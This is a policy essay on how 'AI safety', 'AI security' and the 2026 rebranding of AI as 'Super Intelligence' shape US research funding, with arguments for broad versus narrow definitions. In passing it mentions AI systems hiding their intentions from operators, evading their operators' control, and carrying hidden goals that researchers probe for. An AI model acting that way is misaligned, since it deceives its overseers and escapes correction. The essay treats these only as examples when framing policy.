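The White House has since given research agencies newer instructions in its memorandum on research priorities for the 2028 budget. Brian Stone, who was performing the duties of NSF's director, told scientists in September that the agency's direction was consistent with that memorandum (*NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, 2026). He listed "harnessing AI to accelerate discovery" among the changes under way, which means using AI to do science rather than researching how to make AI safe.

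Stone also announced that NSF was consolidating and simplifying its funding opportunities. Discovery calls would support basic research within a discipline, and applicants would not have to address later development. Consolidation could matter more to safety research than any change of name. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call could exclude routine accuracy work because it was a separate programme with its own conditions. If NSF merged such a programme into a general computer science call, a project on shutdown procedures would still be eligible, but so would nearly everything else, and the exclusion would probably disappear.

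### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. President Biden had promised safe, secure and trustworthy AI in his 2023 order. The new order's title keeps only security from that list, and most of its text is about computer networks.

The order's main technical term is "covered frontier model". The order requires several agencies to develop a classified way of measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a compulsory licence.

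The Biden order's definition of a dangerous model covered cyber-attacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and the evasion of human control. The 2026 definition keeps only cyber-attacks. It would exclude a model that could guide a novice through making a pandemic virus, or one that hid its intentions from its operators, unless that model was also good at hacking. In practice, the same few models may well be the strongest in all three areas. The government could also look for deception during its 30 days of access, but the order does not require it to.

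Sartori asked that anyone who uses a general term be able to say what it excludes. Here the officials can say what "covered" excludes, but only to people with the right clearance. A university researcher can learn that the label depends on cyber capability, but not how much capability is enough, unless the agencies choose to share their assessments. If an agency put "covered frontier models" in the scope clause of an open call, applicants could not check whether they met the condition.

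The new label also has a more supportive use than the old one. The Department of Homeland Security is to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The bank with the loan model might therefore use one of these models to help defend its network, without anyone checking whether its loan decisions are fair.

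One clause on research money gave the Office of Management and Budget 30 days to determine whether any existing grant programmes had funds that could go to applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 2 July 2026. The order creates no new fund, so any money would come from programmes that Congress had set up for other purposes. Rip and Voß's account of sustainability research suggests that scientists could then find that projects they had already planned fit the new priority.

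The clause is also ambiguous. It could mean using advanced AI to find flaws in software, or finding flaws in advanced AI, and adding a preposition would make clear which. The neighbouring paragraph supports the first reading, since it sets up a clearinghouse to scan software for vulnerabilities. If grant officers took the second reading, they could fund people who search language models for hidden goals or for ways around their safeguards.

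### Whether "security" is narrower than "safety"

"AI security" only partly overlaps with "AI safety". Security work protects something against a person or group who means harm, while "AI safety" in its broad sense also covers accidents and injustice. But a good deal of security work falls outside both the broad and narrow senses of "AI safety".

| Problem | AI safety, broad sense | AI safety, narrow sense | Security |
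|---|---|---|---|
| The loan model refuses women who would repay | Yes | No | No |
| A self-driving car does not recognise a snow-covered stop sign | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot helps a terrorist make a pandemic virus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A rival state copies a company's most advanced model | Only if someone may use the copy to do harm | Only if the harm may be catastrophic | Yes |
| A burglar breaks into an ordinary web server without using AI | No | No | Yes |
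| An advanced system evades its operators on its own initiative | Yes | Yes | Only if the system itself counts as the attacker |

Replacing "safety" with "security" adds one required property and drops another, so it is not a move up or down a single ladder of abstraction in Sartori's sense. The added property is an attacker, which excludes the loan model and the snow. The harm also no longer has to come from an AI system, so the web server now qualifies. The change of name alone therefore doesn't show whether a programme is open to more or fewer proposals.

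For people who fear losing control of AI, much depends on whether a government's idea of security treats the AI itself as a possible attacker. Britain's institute in effect does, since the Alignment Project seeks ways to stop AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when the systems may attempt it. Some researchers on loss of control like this approach because security testers look for the worst thing a system can do and aren't reassured by a good average score. Executive Order 14409 points the other way. It directs prosecutors to pursue people who use AI or AI agents to break into computers, and it aims to harden government and private systems against "external threats", a phrase that doesn't obviously cover a system its own operators can't control.

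The same word can therefore cover most of AI safety in the narrow sense in one country and little more than computer security in the other. Replacing "safety" with "security" also affects which researchers can qualify without changing their work much. They used to be people who make classifiers robust to fog, and now they are people who find bugs in software. ARIA's 2026 call for verified software under the title "Safeguarded AI" is already open to people who find bugs. Cybersecurity is an old and well-staffed field, so a programme that adopts the word without a narrow scope clause would easily attract proposals unrelated to the control of AI.

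### "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to call AI "super intelligence". He had argued at the United Nations General Assembly that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and had asked his followers on social media to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super". Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), on 29 September.

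Agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". As far as the law permits, the rule covers letters, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, notes that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording unless someone amends them.

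Accounts of the legal definition differ slightly. Wiley writes that SI "encompasses" the existing statutory definition of AI, which might leave room for a broader meaning. Stanciuc calls it the same definition. The privacy lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), thinks the order covers the same technologies for now and calls the immediate change linguistic. The order supports Stanciuc's and Dickey's reading. Its definition, as quoted by NIST, applies for the purposes of the order and "except where otherwise provided by law", so it cannot widen or narrow existing statutes.

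The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, now uses the term "Super Intelligence" in its grant policy. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), an NIH notice to grant applicants dated 23 October, copies the definition of artificial intelligence from the National AI Initiative Act and changes one word, in square brackets. The notice defines Super Intelligence as a machine-based system that can, for objectives that people set, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. It directs questions to the agency's Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

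By that definition, the bank's loan model and the potato drone are both Super Intelligence. Croxton (2026) points out in *'Super Intelligence'* that the phrase was already a term of art. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularised it in a 2014 book, meant an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every field. The federal usage drops that requirement. Readers who look up the definition will not be misled, but someone who sees only the title of a grant may well be, which is the kind of damage Sartori had in mind.

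Some members of Congress still use the older meaning of "superintelligence". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to ban it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Meanwhile, NSF's web page *Super Intelligence* describes the agency as a major federal funder of "SI research". The bill and the page refer to different things, but a voter who reads both could reasonably think that NSF is funding what the bill would forbid.

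The definition may still change. The order gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to submit a proposed federal definition of SI and possible changes to the statutory definition of AI. No new definition appears to have been published by early December, though Kratsios could have submitted one privately. Wiley expects any change to affect the laws that authorise AI research at NSF and the Department of Energy, so a definition that required superhuman ability could narrow federal research programmes considerably if Congress accepted it.

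The new term, "super intelligence" (SI), already appears in funding announcements. NSF has published new opportunities in support of what it calls the second annual Presidential SI Challenge, a competition that began in 2025 as the Presidential AI Challenge. This is the clearest case so far of the same work under another name, since neither the technology nor the concerns have changed. The new name makes the work harder to trace. Searching federal grants for "artificial intelligence" may miss new programmes, while a search for "super intelligence" will return other AI work along with research on systems far more capable than people. NIST has kept the old term on its topic page because many of its earlier publications use it.

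## Whether "AI safety" should be a broad or a narrow term

Some researchers want "AI safety" to cover every harm from AI, some want to keep it for catastrophes, and some distrust the word "safety" altogether. They have to persuade other people to adopt their usage, whereas a president can change what federal agencies call AI by signing an order. Most of these researchers have a field of research in mind, so their arguments may not apply to a grant programme.

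### The case for a broad term

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would accept this definition but don't follow it, because those researchers treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal or as part of another field.

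The definition is broad, but it excludes some work, as Sartori wanted any general term to. It excludes a study of who may legitimately exercise power through AI, because that study is about legitimacy, not harm. It also excludes the work of a team that helps the bank explain to applicants why it refused them loans, if the team does this only because people deserve an explanation and not to reduce harm. Some fairness research may not qualify either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that AI safety researchers take for granted that an outcome is harmful and measurable, and some scholars of fairness doubt that fairness is measurable.

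Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between definitions by asking what a concept of AI safety is for, a method philosophers call conceptual engineering. They say the concept should explain why the field's central projects belong together and help reduce the harm AI does. They then compare their definition with two rivals, one that limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

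On the first purpose, they argue that the catastrophe definition leaves out too much. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods don't depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, because its training text contained both. The engineering definition leaves out other work, such as proposals to license large models and philosophical work on whether intelligent agents would seek power. All these projects aim to reduce harm. A still wider definition would include projects with no shared aim, so they conclude that theirs has the right breadth.

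For the second purpose, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects and chooses experts to consult by how much harm from AI they are likely to help prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harms from future systems, and the third counts only work that uses engineering methods. Each restriction lowers the ranking of some useful projects, so the first community should prevent the most harm.

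One worry is that research on catastrophe would lose priority in the first community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it had more merit than other ways of reducing harm. They suspect it has less, in which case a community that favours it is making the world less safe.

This is a good argument for ranking projects well, but a weaker one about wording. The first community has both a broad definition and reviewers who rank every project correctly, and its results come almost entirely from the reviewers. A government can adopt the definition without getting such reviewers. In the earlier example of 200 eligible proposals and 20 awards, reviewers with no preference about subject gave catastrophic risk two awards on average because it made up a tenth of the proposals, not because they found that it lacked merit.

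The comparison also depends on there being a single ranking of research priorities. If one agency funds work on catastrophe and another funds work on fairness, a narrow definition at the first does not lower the priority of fairness research at the second. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to that split whatever the agencies were called, because they want the two groups of researchers to share conferences, journals and company teams. Their underlying disagreement with the other side is about whether the two groups should work together.

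### Who feels welcome, and whose harms count

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, who reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, give more practical reasons for an inclusive field. They argue that tying AI safety to human extinction may put off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, lead the public to think that the field deals with nothing else, and make people who doubt the predictions of extinction resist safety measures in general. The two researchers add that a wider range of participants could bring more funding and new perspectives on extinction itself, which they still consider important.

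These are predictions about how people will react, which a review of papers can't test. If talk of extinction makes sceptics resist safety measures, as the third predicts, talk of bias may also make opponents of diversity programmes resist them. Which group is larger, or has more votes in a legislature, varies by country and by year.

There is better evidence that safety and ethics researchers mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They classified researchers by the keywords in their papers and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one group. Only 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the groups. The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest,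 because about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used keywords from both subjects. Roytburg and Miller think the groups have plenty to share. For example, transparency research in ethics and interpretability research in safety both deal with opaque models.

This supports Harding and Kirk-Giannini's complaint but not necessarily their remedy. Although governments had used "AI safety" broadly since 2023, most of these researchers still worked within their own group. The study pools all six years, however, so a recent rise in collaboration between groups might not be visible in the figure. Funders can also ask for collaboration directly, as NSF did when it required its trustworthy AI institutes to combine three dimensions in one framework.

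The title of Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson's 2023 article in *Science*, "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", raises the question of whose harms count. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, Lazar and Nelson argue that a purely technical agenda can't settle how to hold AI companies accountable or how to govern a technology that may transform society. They want researchers to study AI together with the institutions and people around it, and to listen to more of those people. In November 2023, Lazar helped organise a meeting along these lines that, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024), brought safety researchers together with people who work on fairness and accountability.

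Their argument is partly about method, and that part is compatible with a narrow term. Someone who studies only loss of control still needs to know why a company might ignore its own engineers' warnings, and a sociologist may be the right person to find out. The part about the choice of harms is harder to reconcile with a narrow term. If a small group of specialists decides that only catastrophes count as safety problems, a woman who can't get a mortgage has no say in whether her problem counts.

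### The case for separate names

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks' AI to make fair loans are different projects and should have different names. "Broadening definitions is usually foolish," he said, because people do better to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name their specific concern, such as "deepfakes".

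Harding and Kirk-Giannini's best answer is that different problems can have a common cause, as hate speech and bomb instructions do. Such problems may still need different standards. Suppose users make 10,000 attempts to get racist insults from a chatbot and 10,000 to get instructions for making a pandemic virus, and a filter blocks 99 per cent of the harmful answers, letting through 100 of each. A company might reasonably call that good progress on insults, but giving out instructions for the virus 100 times would be unacceptable.

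*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, gives a related reason for a narrow scope. It covers only harms severe enough to "significantly harm humanity", because nobody can wait to see such harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. It leaves out accidental mistakes by AI on the grounds that ordinary testing should handle most of them. A bank can audit last year's refusals, compensate the women it turned away and correct the model. People working to prevent extinction get no second attempt, so they have to act on weaker evidence, and a reviewer who expects the bank's kind of data will score their proposals lower. This difference in evidence seems a stronger reason for a separate programme than the difference in subject.

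Research with a narrow purpose can still cover a broad range of projects. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, used the separate term "existential safety" for preventing human extinction and examined 29 research directions that might serve it. These include explainability and getting models to report their confidence accurately, both of which people also pursue for many other reasons. For each direction, they described a scenario in which the work would help and considered how it might backfire. They also warned that a technique that works on today's systems but fails on more powerful ones could give a false sense of security.

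Harding and Kirk-Giannini regard a demand for that kind of explanation as gatekeeping. Two teams might run the same experiments on a current model, but only the team that already believes in catastrophic risk would think to say that the results apply to future systems. The potato engineer's fog detector, for example, might help to monitor an advanced AI agent, but it would never occur to her to say so.

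Their own definition has the same weakness, because it depends on a project's aims. Two teams could improve the same classifier, and only the one that mentioned preventing harm would count as doing AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also accept that the link between present and future systems is more plausible in some cases than in others, which gives a funder reason to ask about it. A journal can publish the fog detector and let readers find uses for it, but an agency with money for 20 projects has to guess in advance which will be useful.

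### Bundling and political attack

In March 2024 people who favoured a narrow term also worried about the politics of a broad one. Someone who attended a meeting of the White House's AI advisory committee told Albergotti that conservatives might dismiss all of AI safety as "woke AI" if the term covered contentious subjects, such as content moderation, as well as uncontentious ones, such as stopping biological weapons. Albergotti shared the concern and compared using the broad term to giving an American workplace safety agency the extra jobs of preventing discrimination, retraining workers and cutting carbon emissions.

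The following year, the Trump administration removed both "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from a research agreement, which seemed to prove them right. But the work on discrimination, the contentious part, lost far more than the work on weapons and control. Bundling the two may therefore have deprived the uncontentious research of the name "AI safety" without changing much of the research itself.

The narrow meaning also had critics. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. They blame speculation about rogue AI for making safety sound like hand-wringing. If they are right, a term that covered only catastrophe might have fared no better in 2025 than a broad one. In her reply to Albergotti, Nelson said that addressing harms such as consumer fraud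 against old people had some support in both parties, so a broad term can attract allies too.

### Doubts about the word "safety"

A third group of critics thinks the word "safety" can make harmful systems look respectable. In *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic*, Deepak P. (2024) argues that people call a system safe when nothing visibly goes wrong. If an AI rejects a job applicant because of her race, she may never learn the reason, so she can't complain, and the harm stays hidden. Unless safety also requires openness about how a system decides, a company could sell discriminatory policing or insurance software as "safe AI".

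Brian Chen of the research organisation Data & Society worries instead that the word "safety" limits the remedies people think of. *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”* (Chen, 2023) draws on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of American policing. The Truman administration wanted to protect Black Americans from white mobs, and promised a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, this made lawful police violence look legitimate, and reformers ended up improving police procedure. Chen fears that AI campaigners will likewise win audits and risk assessments but lose the chance to ask whether a company should collect the data at all.

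Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using the terms of safety engineering without following its methods. Engineers write a safety case to show that a system meets a set risk threshold. In one common scheme, for example, a safety system of the most demanding grade may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Khlaaf and Myers West say AI companies use "safety case" for claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a numerical risk threshold or specifying a use. An official buying AI for the military could then approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

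*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) holds that safety depends on the risk a society will tolerate, whereas security depends on a policy the system's owner writes. By that standard, AI companies' frontier safety frameworks look more like security. Limiting who can use a dangerous model may well reduce risk, but it doesn't establish that the model is safe.

These criticisms apply mostly to people who call a product safe, and much less to people who call a research project safety research. A study that exposes a discriminatory insurance model, for example, makes the model look worse. The criticisms also don't favour either the broad or the narrow meaning. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a company using the narrow term can boast that its model won't help terrorists and say nothing about discrimination. A company can also use the broad term to advertise a model as "safe" because it passed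 a test for bias, even if nobody has tested it for deception. Changing the word would probably not help for long, since Metzinger made much the same complaint about "trustworthy" AI in 2019. It would help more to require anyone who calls a system safe to name the harm, the use and the acceptable level of risk. That would directly answer Khlaaf and Myers West, but it would not satisfy Chen, who wants people to be able to reject a system even if it passes every test.

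### From a field to a budget line

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) borrows a distinction from philosophy between a concept and conceptions of it. Nearly everyone shares a vague concept of justice, but people hold rival conceptions of what it requires. "AI safety" can work the same way. Researchers may agree that they want to prevent harm from AI, and can argue for decades about which harms matter most while still reading each other's papers. Funders have to choose much sooner, because money granted to one project can't go to another.

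Harding and Kirk-Giannini advise funders to be open to research that isn't presented as reducing catastrophic risk. An agency that follows this advice and judges every proposal on merit needs a way to compare very different harms. Suppose one project would prevent 100 unjust mortgage refusals a year, and another would reduce the chance of a disaster that kills a billion people by one in a million, saving 1,000 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in a billion, the second project would save only one life on average. Reviewers can check the mortgage figure against the bank's records, but nobody knows how to tell a reduction of one in a million from one in a billion. Reviewers would also have to decide how many unjust refusals are as bad as one death.

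Better measurement would help somewhat. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes how engineers measure risk in two steps. They tie the values at stake to something observable, then use probabilities to handle uncertainty. The paper finds little evidence that AI safety work consistently does both.

Even with perfect figures, ranking risks would require a choice of values. Khlaaf and Myers West recall that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk, distinguished the risk to each individual from the risk to society of a single event with many deaths. If AI-driven lorries killed 100 people every year, and another AI system had a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10,000 at once, both would cause an average of 100 deaths a year. A reviewer who thinks that mass death does extra damage to a society would rank the second risk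 higher, while one who counts only the odds facing each person would rank them equally.

Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only supply the numbers, and the public and its representatives should decide which risks to accept. Grant reviewers told to "judge on merit" make that decision themselves, perhaps without noticing. Legislators could make it openly by voting separate sums for fairness and for loss of control, but they would need separate names for the two. If new evidence then showed that loss of control was much more or less likely than people had thought, those separate budget lines might stay fixed for years, whereas an agency with one broad programme could move the money at once.

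It is also hard to decide what a narrow programme should cover. Critch and Krueger chose extinction as their threshold because it is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees that it matters, but a virus that killed a billion people would not meet that threshold. The phrase "significantly harm humanity" includes that virus but sets no minimum number of deaths. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) reserves "safety" for unintended harm. That definition would include accidental bias in the loan model and exclude a terrorist's use of a chatbot to make the virus, which is roughly the reverse of what Yudkowsky wants.

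An imprecise boundary can be good enough for a grant programme. Reviewers may disagree about whether an AI failure that blacks out a city for a week is a catastrophe, but they will agree about the potato drone. An agency can publish examples and let its staff settle doubtful cases, as Britain's Alignment Project did. A broad definition can also be made more precise. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of the Columbia Convening, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes, and leaves each sector to set its own threshold of acceptable risk. That would work for hospitals or banks, which have regulators and records, but it is less clear who would set the threshold for a general-purpose system used in every sector.

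### The 2026 proposal for a shared taxonomy

*Solutions for frontier AI safety* notes that no standards body or international organisation has yet supplied a shared, formal definition of AI safety. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society helped to identify and rank what the neighbouring field of AI security should do next. A standard taxonomy, meaning an agreed set of terms and the relations between them, ranked ninth for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. The experts apparently regard unclear language as a real but secondary problem that is cheap to reduce.

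Gekker and colleagues give examples of terms that people use in different ways. "Trustworthiness" can refer to robustness, transparency or various ethical concerns. "Alignment" can mean doing what a user wants or serving the values of a whole society, and "control" can mean steering AI in general or a particular set of safeguards. "AI security" can mean protecting computers or a nation. They warn that without common terms, funders, researchers and policymakers may work in isolation and miss chances to cooperate.

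The ranking reflects the opinions of a small group, most of whom probably think about security more than fairness, and it doesn't measure how much money or effort confusion wastes. Several of the proposed projects would produce evidence of that waste. Gekker and colleagues suggest surveying how researchers and officials use the main terms, finding ambiguous words in existing laws, and testing whether new definitions improve people's understanding. They also suggest a public glossary listing competing meanings side by side.

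They advise against standardising too early, because some disputes about words are really disputes about aims. A programme officer could learn from a glossary that "AI safety" has a broad and a narrow sense, and might then say which one her call uses. She would still have to decide whether the loan study and the shutdown study should compete for the same money.
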